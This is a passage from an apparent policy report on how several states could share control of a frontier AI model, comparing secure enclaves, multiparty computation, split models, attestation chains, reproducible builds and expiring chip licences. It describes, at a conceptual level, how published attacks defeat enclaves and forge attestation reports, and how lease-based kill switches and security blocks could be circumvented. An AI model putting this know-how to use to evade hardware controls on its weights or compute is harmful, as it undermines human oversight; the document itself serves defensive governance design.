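| Training with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The arithmetic was as fast as before. The delay came from encrypting data and commands on their way between chips. Each command to a GPU took about 16 microseconds, compared with 3.5 without protection. A test program that sent 181 commands for each step took 2.4 times as long with protection on. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

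Yin and Wang measured speed losses of 13 to 27% when serving models on newer Blackwell chips. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. They also cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to about eight, which would help a project that had to restart its model often. Most of their figures come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies sell confidential computing, so the researchers have an interest in showing that the loss is manageable. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed.

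Asad and Grunseid measured the 13% slowdown on a single machine. A slowdown of that size would turn a 100-day training run into one of 113 days, which the consortium could probably accept. But they did not measure training across several machines, so the consortium can't use their result to estimate how much a run on thousands of chips would slow down. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly over the network. The protection blocked this on the hardware they tested, so the data had to go through the CPUs. A newer standard, TDISP, should allow a protected direct path once the chips and software support it.

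### Cheap attacks for whoever can open the server

In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat its enclaves cheaply. Earlier research had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost about $170,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, reported that the attack device cost less than 50 euros and extracted sensitive data after limited access to the server's motherboard.

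Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. A third attack, TEE.fail, worked on the newer DDR5 with equipment costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. It affected the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. The TEE.fail researchers also extracted attestation keys, the secret keys a processor uses to sign reports about itself. They could then run AI jobs outside any enclave and still pass NVIDIA's checks.

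Forged reports would be especially damaging to the consortium. If the members release the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is a genuine enclave, A could use a stolen attestation key to supply that proof for an ordinary computer and receive the weights in readable form. One compromised processor might be enough, since A needs only one copy.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same weakness. When a server writes the same data to the same place in memory, the encrypted result is the same each time. An older Intel enclave for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. A software update alone can't fix the weakness in servers, because the fix requires changes to the processor.

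In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another attack. The team built a small, low-cost device that works at the full speed of DDR5 memory and takes minutes to install. The attack works because server enclaves can't tell old encrypted data from current data. It affects both Intel and AMD processors, and on Intel's the team also used it to forge attestation reports.

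Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but neither plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Both companies exclude physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to stop. In its 2025 white paper, NVIDIA aimed to prevent devices attached to memory connections from leaking data, but it also excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks without that qualification, along with side channels (clues such as timing or memory access patterns that can reveal secrets).

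These exclusions are reasonable for the usual customer. A bank that rents servers from a cloud company mainly worries about hackers and dishonest employees, and the company has good commercial reasons to keep strangers away from its machines. *TEE Anchor* therefore describes guarded data centres as more resistant to these attacks. But in the consortium, the guards work for A, the state most likely to want the weights. A could assign a national laboratory to carry out these attacks, which academic researchers have managed with cheap equipment.

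Attacks can also come through software. The *SKYFALL* attack recovers data from AMD enclaves without any added device. It requires privileged access to the server's software, which a host already has. AMD assigned the flaw a vulnerability number, but when it responded to *TDXRay*, a separate study, it described the side-channel techniques involved as known and outside its threat model.

Vera Rubin uses CPUs that NVIDIA designed, so an attack on Intel or AMD processors wouldn't automatically work on it. But NVIDIA doesn't promise protection against physical attack, so the new racks may not be able to keep out a host state.

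Members can still make an attack harder to hide. Ansari argues that hardware for enforcing agreements between states should reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, because nobody can make it completely tamper-proof. B, C, D and E could seal the servers, install cameras and post their own guards alongside A's. If A's technicians opened a rack, the guards could cut its power, which would erase the keys from its chips. A could expel the guards, attack the running machines and keep whatever it copied, but it would be openly breaking the agreement.

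### Two trials of shared control

In a trial that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, where nobody attacked the hardware, an enclave kept Anthropic's weights hidden from the institute and the institute's test questions hidden from Anthropic. The consortium could use the same arrangement before a vote on deployment. B could test the model without seeing the weights, and A wouldn't see the test questions, so it could not train the model to pass.

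The other experiment is closer to the host-state problem. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, built a prototype with the startup Mithril Security for lending a model to someone the owner doesn't trust. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how it worked:

1. The borrower started an enclave with no model inside it.
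2. The enclave sent the owner a signed report about its hardware and software.
3. The owner checked the report and sent the model in encrypted form, so that only the enclave could read it.
4. Before each answer, the enclave asked the owner's server whether the borrower had any of its allowance left.
5. If the owner shut down that server, the enclave refused all further requests.

This kill switch stops the model unless it receives a signal to continue, whereas an ordinary one needs a stop signal to get through. A borrower that cut the connection would therefore stop its own model. In the consortium, A would be the borrower, and permission to continue would come from members holding nine of the 13 key shares.

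The prototype ran a small medical model called COVIDNet on an Intel processor without GPUs, which is far from a frontier system. Mithril Security no longer maintains the underlying software. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledged that the prototype might not be deployable because it was slow and there were known attacks on the hardware. Later attacks have also broken server versions of the Intel enclave technology that the prototype used. The institute suggested that the United States might one day use this kind of protection to lend advanced models to its allies. An ally with a good hardware laboratory might then be able to keep the model permanently.

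AI companies now have a commercial reason to improve such systems. NVIDIA has published a design for companies that want to run their proprietary models on customers' machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for serving models inside enclaves and describes a design that connects a protected CPU to AI chips that lack enclaves. A company can sue a customer who steals its weights, but B would have no comparable remedy against A.

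### Calculating without seeing the weights

With multiparty computation, computers in several countries each hold numbers that look random, and together they calculate the model's answer. No site ever holds readable weights, so the members don't have to trust a chip in A's building.

A model's most common operation is to multiply weights by input numbers and add the results. Suppose B and C want to multiply a weight of 5 by an input of 3, using arithmetic modulo 17 again. In a method called additive sharing, B holds 12 and C holds 10, which add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17. If both knew the input, B could compute 12 × 3 and C could compute 10 × 3 without exchanging any messages. Their results would add up to 66, or 15 modulo 17, which is the correct answer.

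The inputs have to stay secret too, because the numbers passing through a model reveal information about its weights. If the members also split the input, some of the products they need combine a number from B with one from C. They can avoid revealing those numbers by preparing two random numbers and their product in advance. Neither member knows the totals in the first five rows of this table:

| Value | B's part | C's part | Total modulo 17 |
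|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Input | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| First random number | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second random number | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Product of the random numbers | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Weight minus first random number | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Input minus second random number | 7 | 6 | 13 |

B and C exchange their parts of the last two rows and learn the totals, 1 and 13. These reveal nothing about the weight or the input, because random numbers disguise both. Each member can now calculate its part of the answer:

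- B computes 6 + 1 × 2 + 13 × 2 + 1 × 13 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17.
- C computes 5 + 1 × 5 + 13 × 2 = 36, which is 2 modulo 17.

The parts add up to 15, as they should. The same method works for a matrix, a large grid of weights. Since the weights don't change between answers, the members need to exchange the disguised grid only once. After that, they need to exchange only the much shorter list of disguised inputs for each multiplication.

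Other steps in the model need far more communication. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. B has 13 and C has 2, and neither can tell from its own part whether the total counts as negative. To find out, they have to compare disguised digits over several rounds of messages, and each round must wait for the previous one.

Distance therefore limits how fast the model runs. If a model has 80 layers, each layer needs 50 rounds of messages, and each round takes a tenth of a second between continents (illustrative figures), the model needs 400 seconds to produce one token. Faster chips wouldn't shorten the messages' travel time. Putting all the computers in one building would shorten it, but then A could seize every part.

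Early systems were slow even with the machines close together and models much smaller than frontier models. PUMA, published in 2023, took about five minutes to produce a token with a model of seven billion weights. SIGMA, published in 2024, used GPUs and needed less than a minute with a model of 13 billion weights.

Training this way is not feasible for a frontier model. PUMA's machines exchanged about 1.8 gigabytes to process eight tokens and generate one. At that rate, exchanging the data for ten trillion training tokens would take about 700 years over a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second. Training also involves a second pass through the model to work out how to adjust the weights, and a larger model would need more traffic for each token.

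Running a model this way would give the members very direct control over it. B and C could stop it immediately by disconnecting their computers, because A wouldn't have the missing parts. This control makes multiparty computation attractive for small, sensitive calculations such as threshold signatures, which involve only a few numbers and a few rounds.

Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages by letting one computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers. A could hold encrypted weights, compute an encrypted answer and ask the other members to help decrypt it. They could refuse any request, and A would never see the weights. But Cheng (2025), in *OML*, estimates that this is about 1,000 times slower than ordinary calculation. At that rate, a ten-second answer would take nearly three hours, and a 100-day training run would take about 270 years. The method also requires rounding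 the model's numbers to integers, which can make the model less accurate.

### Keeping parts of the model in different countries

A simpler approach is to leave the weights readable but never put all of them in one country. One proposal described earlier would keep a single essential layer outside A's data centre. Cheng's OML generalises this idea by having the owner keep a small "critical" part of the model and control its use, while others can hold the rest.

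Cheng also shows that an attacker who can obtain unlimited authorised answers can eventually reconstruct what the missing part does. The owner therefore has to limit the number of answers, which would be difficult for the consortium if A's companies and public services used the model every day.

Because the critical part can be small, several members could run it with multiparty computation while A ran the rest normally. If only one of the 80 layers in the earlier example needed multiparty computation, a token would take about five seconds instead of 400. That is too slow for conversation but might suit an overnight research job.

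A weaker version of OML hides secret question-and-answer pairs in a model as fingerprints. Researchers put 24,576 of these pairs into a model with eight billion weights without reducing its usefulness. B would have to send the secret questions to a suspect model to recognise it as a stolen copy, so it couldn't detect a copy that A used only inside its own laboratories.

Pluralis, a company working on decentralised training, proposes changing the parts over time so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. It calls the result an unextractable protocol model. Suppose B holds one layer and C the next. On Monday, B multiplies its layer's output by 3 and C divides its input by 3, so the whole model behaves as before. On Tuesday, they use 7. Someone who combines B's Monday layer with C's Tuesday layer gets a model that doesn't work properly. Real systems use random matrices in place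 of single numbers.

This defence works only if a thief can't copy every part at the same time. A can do that if all the machines are in its data centre. A thief with mismatched parts could also try to repair them through further training. The parts therefore need to be in different countries, and no member should hold so much of the model that it could easily replace the rest.

Training across borders doesn't always split the weights between countries. In the methods that save the most bandwidth, each site trains a full copy of the model and occasionally shares its changes with the others. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights this way across three continents. The low-bandwidth Google DeepMind research mentioned earlier uses the same method. In the consortium, this approach would give every participating member a complete set of weights, so any of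 five states could defect, instead of only one.

The alternative is to give each country different layers and pass the intermediate results between them. If, for illustration, each token sends 16,384 two-byte numbers across the border in each direction, ten trillion tokens produce about 330 million gigabytes of traffic each way. A link carrying 100 gigabytes a second each way would take about 38 days to move it, compared with 700 years under PUMA's method. Many batches can be in transit at once, so distance matters less for training than for answering a single question.

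Such a link would be expensive, but its capacity doesn't rule out training in parts. The harder problem is that several members would need large data centres running at a similar speed, and a failure in one country would halt training in the others. Each member could also read and copy its own layers.

### A choice for each job

Multiparty computation suits key handling, because the calculations are small and no member has to trust another member's facility. An enclave is usually enough for evaluation. The test is short and uses few machines, so both sides can inspect the equipment and watch it throughout.

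Deployment requires enclaves if the model has to answer many users quickly. The members should have their own guards at the site and treat the racks as tamper-evident. If a model is so dangerous that even one stolen copy would be unacceptable, the members could keep an essential part of it outside A and accept slower answers.

The choice is hardest for training. If nearly all the chips are in A's data centre, enclaves are the only practical option, but A can still steal the weights if it is prepared to attack the hardware. Members that can't accept this risk have to spread the model's layers across several countries from the first day of training, before any one site holds a useful model.

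| Option | Speed | What members have to trust | Strongest adversary resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | 1–40% slower for answers and 10–24% slower for training on one machine | The chip makers and whoever guards the servers | Insider or thief without physical access |
| Enclaves under joint guard | The same, plus time for inspections | That A won't expel the guards and attack the servers | Host state that wants to avoid detection |
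| Multiparty computation | Seconds to minutes per token; not feasible for frontier training | That no group without 67 votes obtains enough parts | Host state |
| Homomorphic encryption | About 1,000 times slower | The mathematics and the holders of the decryption key | Host state |
| Model split among countries | Depends on distance for answers and on link capacity for training | That no member collects or cheaply replaces the other parts | Host state, if it holds only a limited part |

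## Let every member check the enforcement software and hardware

The faster ways of running a shared model all depend on signed reports from A's machines. B can't send an inspector every time a server restarts, so B's computers have to check remotely that the server is genuine and runs the software B approved.

### From start-up to key release

Suppose the members have voted to run the model, and one of A's servers needs the key to the weights. The release takes seven steps:

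1. The server starts with a small program built permanently into its processor.
2. That program computes a fingerprint of the next piece of software, adds it to a protected register and only then runs the software. Each layer does the same for the next, up to the program that runs the model.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
4. B's key server sends the enclave a random number.
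5. The processor signs a report containing the register, the enclave's public key and B's random number.
6. B's key server checks the signature and compares the register with the value for the version B approved.
7. If everything matches, B's key server encrypts its contribution with the enclave's public key and sends it.

B contributes either its key shares or a partial decryption made with them. Once members holding nine of the 13 key shares have contributed, the enclave can decrypt the weights. Each member should run these checks on its own equipment. If all the members relied on one checking service, they would repeat the mistake of Bybit's signers, who all trusted the same web page.

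Software can add to the register but can't erase it. In a toy version, each new fingerprint changes the register to three times its old value plus the fingerprint, modulo 17. Layers with fingerprints 4, 9 and 2 take the register from 0 to 4, then 4, then 14. If A swaps the middle layer for one with fingerprint 10, the register ends at 0, and B refuses. In this toy version, A could choose a third layer that brings the value back to 14. Real systems use hash functions, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

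The random number prevents A from submitting an old report. Including the enclave's public key prevents A from attaching a key of its own to a genuine report.

| Link in the chain | What B has to assume |
|---|---|
| The first program measures the next one | A can't alter or skip the first program |
| The processor signs the report | Its signing key exists nowhere else |
| The vendor's certificate identifies the processor | The vendor has never certified a fake |
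| The register matches | The approved software does what B thinks it does |
| The enclave keeps the weights to itself | Nobody can read them out of the hardware |

The TEE.fail researchers disproved the assumption about signing keys by extracting such keys from processors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack on start-up. Someone who disturbs a chip's power supply at the right moment can make it accept firmware with an invalid signature, unless the chip has protections such as repeating the check.

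A report also describes only the moment when the processor signed it. Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the members could send each chip a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would leave little time to modify the hardware unnoticed. A missed reply wouldn't prove tampering, because AI chips often break down. The members could also use the reply time to work out how far away a chip could be. A chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, since no signal travels faster than light.

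### The chip vendor as an unlisted key-holder

B's key server accepts a processor as genuine if it has a certificate that the vendor has signed with its root key. Anyone who controls the root key can certify an ordinary computer as an enclave. The vendor has no vote in the consortium, but once the members approve a release to 1,000 chips, A needs only the vendor's help to get a readable copy of the weights, because one fake chip is enough. If the vendor is based in A, A's government could order it to certify the fake.

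The members can make this harder by keeping their own lists of chips. Their inspectors would watch the installation and record each chip's public key, and their key servers would refuse any chip not on the list, whatever certificate it had. Harack and colleagues mention a very simple way to identify the hardware itself, by gluing glitter to a chip and photographing the pattern. A list doesn't help if the vendor kept copies of the private keys, so the chips need to generate their own keys, and somebody has to verify that they do.

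Another remedy is to require certificates from several vendors. Apple did this in June 2026, when it extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for answering AI requests from iPhones and other devices, to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data must have its software verified through roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent register of the hardware.

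The vendors are separate companies, but they are all subject to the same government. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists Google's security chip, Intel's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs as the protections. All three companies are American. So is DigiCert, which provides attestation independent of Google's own, according to InfoQ (2026). The consortium needs at least one root key outside A's jurisdiction. Even then, a second certificate protects only against forged reports. A hidden flaw in a GPU could expose the weights without any forgery, because the GPU already has them in readable form.

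### Open designs and closed factories

Members can avoid relying on a vendor's secret design by using a published one. OpenTitan, a project led by Google and the British non-profit lowRISC, publishes the design of a complete security chip, and production began in 2025. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, is a smaller block that chip makers can build into their own processors. Anyone can look for backdoors in these designs. But publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, and somebody still has to certify each finished chip.

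Harack and colleagues conclude that even a wealthy state probably can't check an advanced chip without destroying it. Such chips have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and inspectors would have to photograph each layer and then strip it off to reach the next. No one can prove, either, that the chip inspectors destroyed was identical to the one they kept.

Destroying random samples works well against widespread tampering. If A had altered 1% of a large shipment, dismantling 300 chips would catch at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, assuming the inspectors recognised the alteration. But A might need only one altered chip to steal the weights, and if A had altered one chip out of 10,000, dismantling 100 would find it only 1% of the time.

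The members could instead supervise production together, from design to packaging. This would require the leading chip companies to expose trade secrets that keep them ahead of competitors, so Harack and colleagues expect the companies and their governments to resist. They think the approach would be more promising if someone could invent a way to supervise a factory without revealing its methods.

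A more realistic plan is to check one small chip thoroughly and make everything else pass through it. Petrie and Aarne propose enforcing the rules with an extra processor that has a simple, public design and sits between the AI chip and the network, perhaps in the network card. Manufacturers could make it with older technology that inspectors can examine. Three such processors from different makers could run the same instructions and follow the majority, so a backdoor in one wouldn't decide the outcome. But using more suppliers may also give a saboteur more chances to disrupt the machines.

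The unchecked AI chip could still leak secrets through its power consumption, which A can measure. Suppose a hidden circuit could send 1,000 bits a second this way. Leaking two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only a quarter of a second, and A could then decrypt the weights already stored on its disks. The small checked processor should therefore hold the decryption key and never pass it to the AI chip.

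Replacing network cards would be quicker than redesigning AI chips. Based on Petrie and Aarne's estimates, building the protections into new chips and replacing the old chips at the frontier would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

### Enclosures that erase their secrets

A protective enclosure can make tampering visible or respond to it. Seals and cameras are enough if the members only want to know that A opened a server. To stop A from using a chip after opening it, Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure that wipes the chip's secrets, including the key it uses to sign reports. B's key server would then send the chip nothing, because the chip could no longer sign a valid report. The enclosure could also blow thousands of microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The tamper sensors would be separate from the processor that enforces the rules, so that nobody, including A's partners, could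 trigger them remotely and destroy A's data centre.

Some designs derive the secret from the enclosure. The chip measures the electrical properties of a mesh in the walls and turns them into a key, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond within milliseconds.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. These products protect small security processors, while an enclosure for AI chips has to let out far more heat. Technicians also have to be able to replace broken parts without setting off the tamper alarm. Enclosing the memory as well would make the cheap attacks on memory connections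 much harder.

### Match the program to its source code

B's reviewers read source code, but A's machines run a compiled program, which is source code translated into instructions for the processor. If A supplies the compiled program, B needs evidence that it came from the code the reviewers read.

A reproducible build lets members check that the compiled enforcement software matches its source code. Compiling the same code twice can give two different files, because the compiler may record the time, the folder name or the order in which it read the files. Developers can hold all of these constant. Each member then compiles the code on its own computers and compares the resulting file's fingerprint with the others'. If one member has secretly added an instruction, its fingerprint won't match.

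People who read only a program's public code repository can miss a backdoor, as a case from 2024 shows. In March of that year, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the tool's maintainer, then added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers. The attacker disguised the malicious code as test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public repository.

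Anyone who rebuilt the tool from that package would have got the same backdoored program, with a matching fingerprint. The consortium should therefore build only from the exact files its reviewers read, and keep those files few enough to read properly. A government could easily pay an engineer to spend two years becoming a trusted contributor to the enforcement software.

The compiler may also be compromised. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 how a compiler could add a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. It could also detect when it was compiling a new version of itself and add the same malicious code to that version. The source code of both programs would look clean. If all five members used that compiler, their fingerprints would match even though all five programs contained the backdoor.

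David Wheeler, a computer scientist, proposed a check called diverse double-compiling in 2005:

1. B compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The new compiler should behave like the suspect one, although its file will differ.
2. B uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. B compares the result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect is honest and its builds are reproducible, the two files are identical.

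The check fails only if the unrelated compiler contains a matching backdoor. Each member can pick a different one and keep its choice secret. The Guix project, which makes a version of Linux, instead builds its compilers from a 357-byte program that a person can check by hand.

The members also need a shared log of every approved version. They can add entries to it, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. The log combines the versions' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single number covers all of them. Changing any entry changes that number. With a million entries, about 20 intermediate fingerprints are enough to prove that a particular version is in the log. The members should regularly compare the number with one another, because otherwise A could show B one log and C another.

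### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a system of this kind for the public. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, and Apple promises that even its own staff can't read it. The phone is in B's position and Apple is in A's. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request only for servers whose attested software matches an entry in a public log. The servers can't load new code while running, and administrators can't log in to them.

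Apple also photographs server components at high resolution before sealing each machine and switching on its tamper sensor. When the servers arrive at the data centre, several teams check them again while an outside observer watches. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) records that Ernst & Young examined the company's statement about its controls over this process for the year to April 2026.

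Apple publishes the compiled software but only part of the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild most of it. SecurityWeek reported that the published parts include the program that checks attestations, and that Apple offers $50,000 to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. Apple alone decides which software its devices will trust, whereas in the consortium each member's key server would have its own list of approved versions.

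Apple also has the advantage that breaking into one of its servers does limited damage. It routes requests so that an attacker can't steer a chosen person's data to a compromised server, and each server can decrypt only a small portion of requests. A server in the consortium's data centre, by contrast, may hold the entire model, so one successful attack could expose all of it.

In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* described a serious flaw in the software that prepares Apple's servers for use. An attacker could use it to bypass the privacy protections and redirect some of a server's data. One check that might have prevented this was an empty function in the published source code. Sentry's researcher found the flaw with Apple's research tools and received $150,000.

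Publication worked in this case, because an outsider found the flaw and told Apple. But attestation couldn't have revealed it, since the affected servers were running exactly the software Apple had approved. A state that found such a flaw in the consortium's software probably wouldn't report it for a reward. Harack and colleagues still recommend paying outsiders to look for flaws, because even the United States and China might overlook some.

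### How much members can rebuild today

The operating system is the easiest layer to check. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, consists of tens of thousands of packages, and volunteers can reproduce well over 90% of them exactly. The consortium needs only a small selection of packages and could leave out any that can't be reproduced.

Drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls its hardware, are only partly open. NVIDIA has published the source code for the central part of its Linux driver since 2022, but the rest remains closed. The GPU's firmware is also closed, and NVIDIA signs it, so members can confirm which version a chip is running but can't compile it themselves.

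This is a large gap. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors, one of which can access everything in the GPU, including its memory. NVIDIA could let cleared reviewers from all five states read the firmware and build it in a guarded room. That would require less disclosure than publishing it, but NVIDIA would have to agree, and its home government might object.

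### Prove that the software follows its rules

A formal proof shows that a program works in every case within the proof's assumptions, while testing covers only the cases someone tried. Engineers write a precise specification of what the program must do, then write a mathematical proof that the code always does it. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with under 10,000 lines of code, which took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. In May, Apple had published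 a plan for formally verifying its main cryptographic library.

The consortium could therefore prove much more about its enforcement software than a designer would have planned a few years ago. The members wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs, because each could run the checking program itself. They would still have to read the specification. Suppose it required only eight key shares instead of nine. A, D and E have eight between them, so software proved to meet that specification would let them unlock the weights.

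Proofs also depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. For example, Anthropic reports a proof that test programs built from one of the libraries can't crash with a memory error, but the proof covers only programs that do one task at a time, with inputs up to a set size. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. A proof of a program's logic usually doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing or power use. NVIDIA appears to have formally verified some of the security logic in its GPUs, but other governments can't check such a proof without seeing the code.

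The best candidates are small programs with simple rules, such as the one that counts key shares and the one that encrypts outgoing weights.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

Arms inspectors had a similar problem with their instruments. To confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, an inspector may want to measure its radiation, but detailed measurements could reveal the warhead's design. The host worries that the instrument will record too much, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to give the result the host wants.

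Britain and Norway began working on this together in 2007 and developed a device that takes the full measurement inside a sealed box and shows only whether the object passed. Both took part in the design and kept the electronics simple enough for each to examine. Under a common procedure for such equipment, the host supplies several identical units, and the inspector picks some at random to use and others to take home and dismantle.

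In 2019, the Princeton researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a similar device around a processor designed in the 1970s, the model used in early Apple computers. Nobody making those chips could have guessed they would one day be used to check warheads. Each chip has only a few thousand transistors, so inspectors can examine its circuit under a microscope.

The device that guards an AI chip's network connection might be nearly that simple, although the chip itself can't be. If A supplied 40 such devices and the other members dismantled 20 at random, they would have a 50% chance of finding a single altered one, compared with 1% for AI chips. The chance is higher because the devices are cheap enough for the members to destroy half of a batch.

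Jointly trusted equipment takes years to develop. Harack and colleagues note that work on equipment to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles began years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. Technical teams from the two countries also worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. The consortium's members would have to start before they had agreed on everything else, and perhaps before they trusted one another enough to share the work.

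### Facts about a run and judgements about harm

Even with perfect equipment, B could check only what A's machines had done, such as whether they ran the approved model, with the approved safeguards, for no more than the approved number of operations. The equipment wouldn't show whether a ministry in A had used the model's answers to plan a cyberattack.

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) describe a scheme in which the people affected by an AI agent can vote on whether it may keep running. Attestation establishes which model ran and how much computing power it used, while a separate process decides whether the agent caused harm. Those involved can challenge that finding. The scheme is restricted to agents whose effects are reversible, since a ruling after a catastrophe would come too late.

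The consortium can apply this division to ordinary disputes. If B suspects that a deployment for hospitals is serving A's army, B's officials need the right to examine a sample of requests and a way to contest A's explanation.

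## Issue approvals that expire

If B contests A's explanation of the hospital deployment, the dispute could last months while the model keeps running. The members can avoid this by making every approval expire at a set time unless enough of them renew it.

### Silence stops the machine

An ordinary kill switch needs a signal to stop the machines, so A can defeat it by cutting a cable. Machines on a lease, as in Mithril Security's prototype, need a signal to keep running, so if A cuts the cable, its machines stop when the current lease runs out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. A smuggled chip on a lease still stops when the lease runs out.

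A lease also means that the members who want to keep a model running have to win a vote, rather than those who want to stop it. B and C have 35 votes between them, so they could never operate a kill switch that needed 67, but they can stop a leased model by not voting to renew its lease.

The drawback is that accidents stop the machine too, because a chip can't distinguish a fire in B's ministry from a refusal. The designer has to make accidental lapses rare without giving A much extra time after a real refusal.

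### Thousands of small locks on each chip

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Every block controls some simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right, and works independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises use.
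3. The authoriser signs a licence for that random number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the circuit, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion.

An attacker usually needs to find only one weak point, but here they have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, many of which are too small for common chip-editing tools. Disturbing the power supply at the right moment might fool one block, but probably not thousands that run their checks at random times. The blocks also contain no secret worth extracting. One weakness, Ansari points out, is that no single protective boundary surrounds blocks spread over a whole chip.

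The design is mainly meant to stop a secret, billion-dollar non-state project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats stopping a state with physical access as a more ambitious target, since the state may have helped design or make the chips. Training a frontier model would take thousands of unlocked chips, but running one would take far fewer. The blocks therefore protect better against unauthorised training than against unauthorised use.

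If A's data centre had 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, every licence renewal would involve a billion random numbers. Instead of signing each one, the members could repeatedly combine them in pairs, as in the log of approved software, until one number remained, and jointly sign that. Each block would receive the signature and about 30 intermediate fingerprints. The block would need a larger circuit than Petrie's, and the circuit would have to check FROST signatures instead of the type Petrie chose.

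A can't replace the permanent public key, but neither can the other members, so they couldn't switch to quantum-resistant signatures without replacing the chips. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that are quantum-resistant and some that use no cryptography. One of the non-cryptographic blocks would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to supply 50 of them, chosen at random. With roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits after five years. Forging a licence would then take around 33 million guesses, or about a year at one guess a second.

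### Slowing an unlicensed chip to 1%

RAND researchers proposed a related scheme, offline licensing, in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides it into three parts: a licence that states how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that limits the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data sent to memory, energy or clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's calculations). Al Ramiah and colleagues note that, because the chip checks the licence itself, the scheme also works in a data centre with no outside connection, where somebody can carry the licences in on a disk.

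RAND's throttle would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance, according to Ansari. That would effectively end a training run, since 30 days of remaining work would take more than eight years. A deployment could continue, though, because 10,000 chips at 1% can still do the work of 100, which may be enough to run a frontier model. A ten-second answer would take about 17 minutes, but the chips could prepare many answers at once. The consortium should insist that machines holding the project's weights stop completely without a license.

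In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a system of expiring licences that could be added to existing chips through a firmware update. The example licence is for one chip, has a serial number and allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would reach that limit in just under a week. Petrie thought a rough prototype would take three months and that the system could be in use within a year. The same licences would later work with more secure hardware. Until then, a well-equipped attacker who could open the chips might get round the firmware.

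### One signature for every chip

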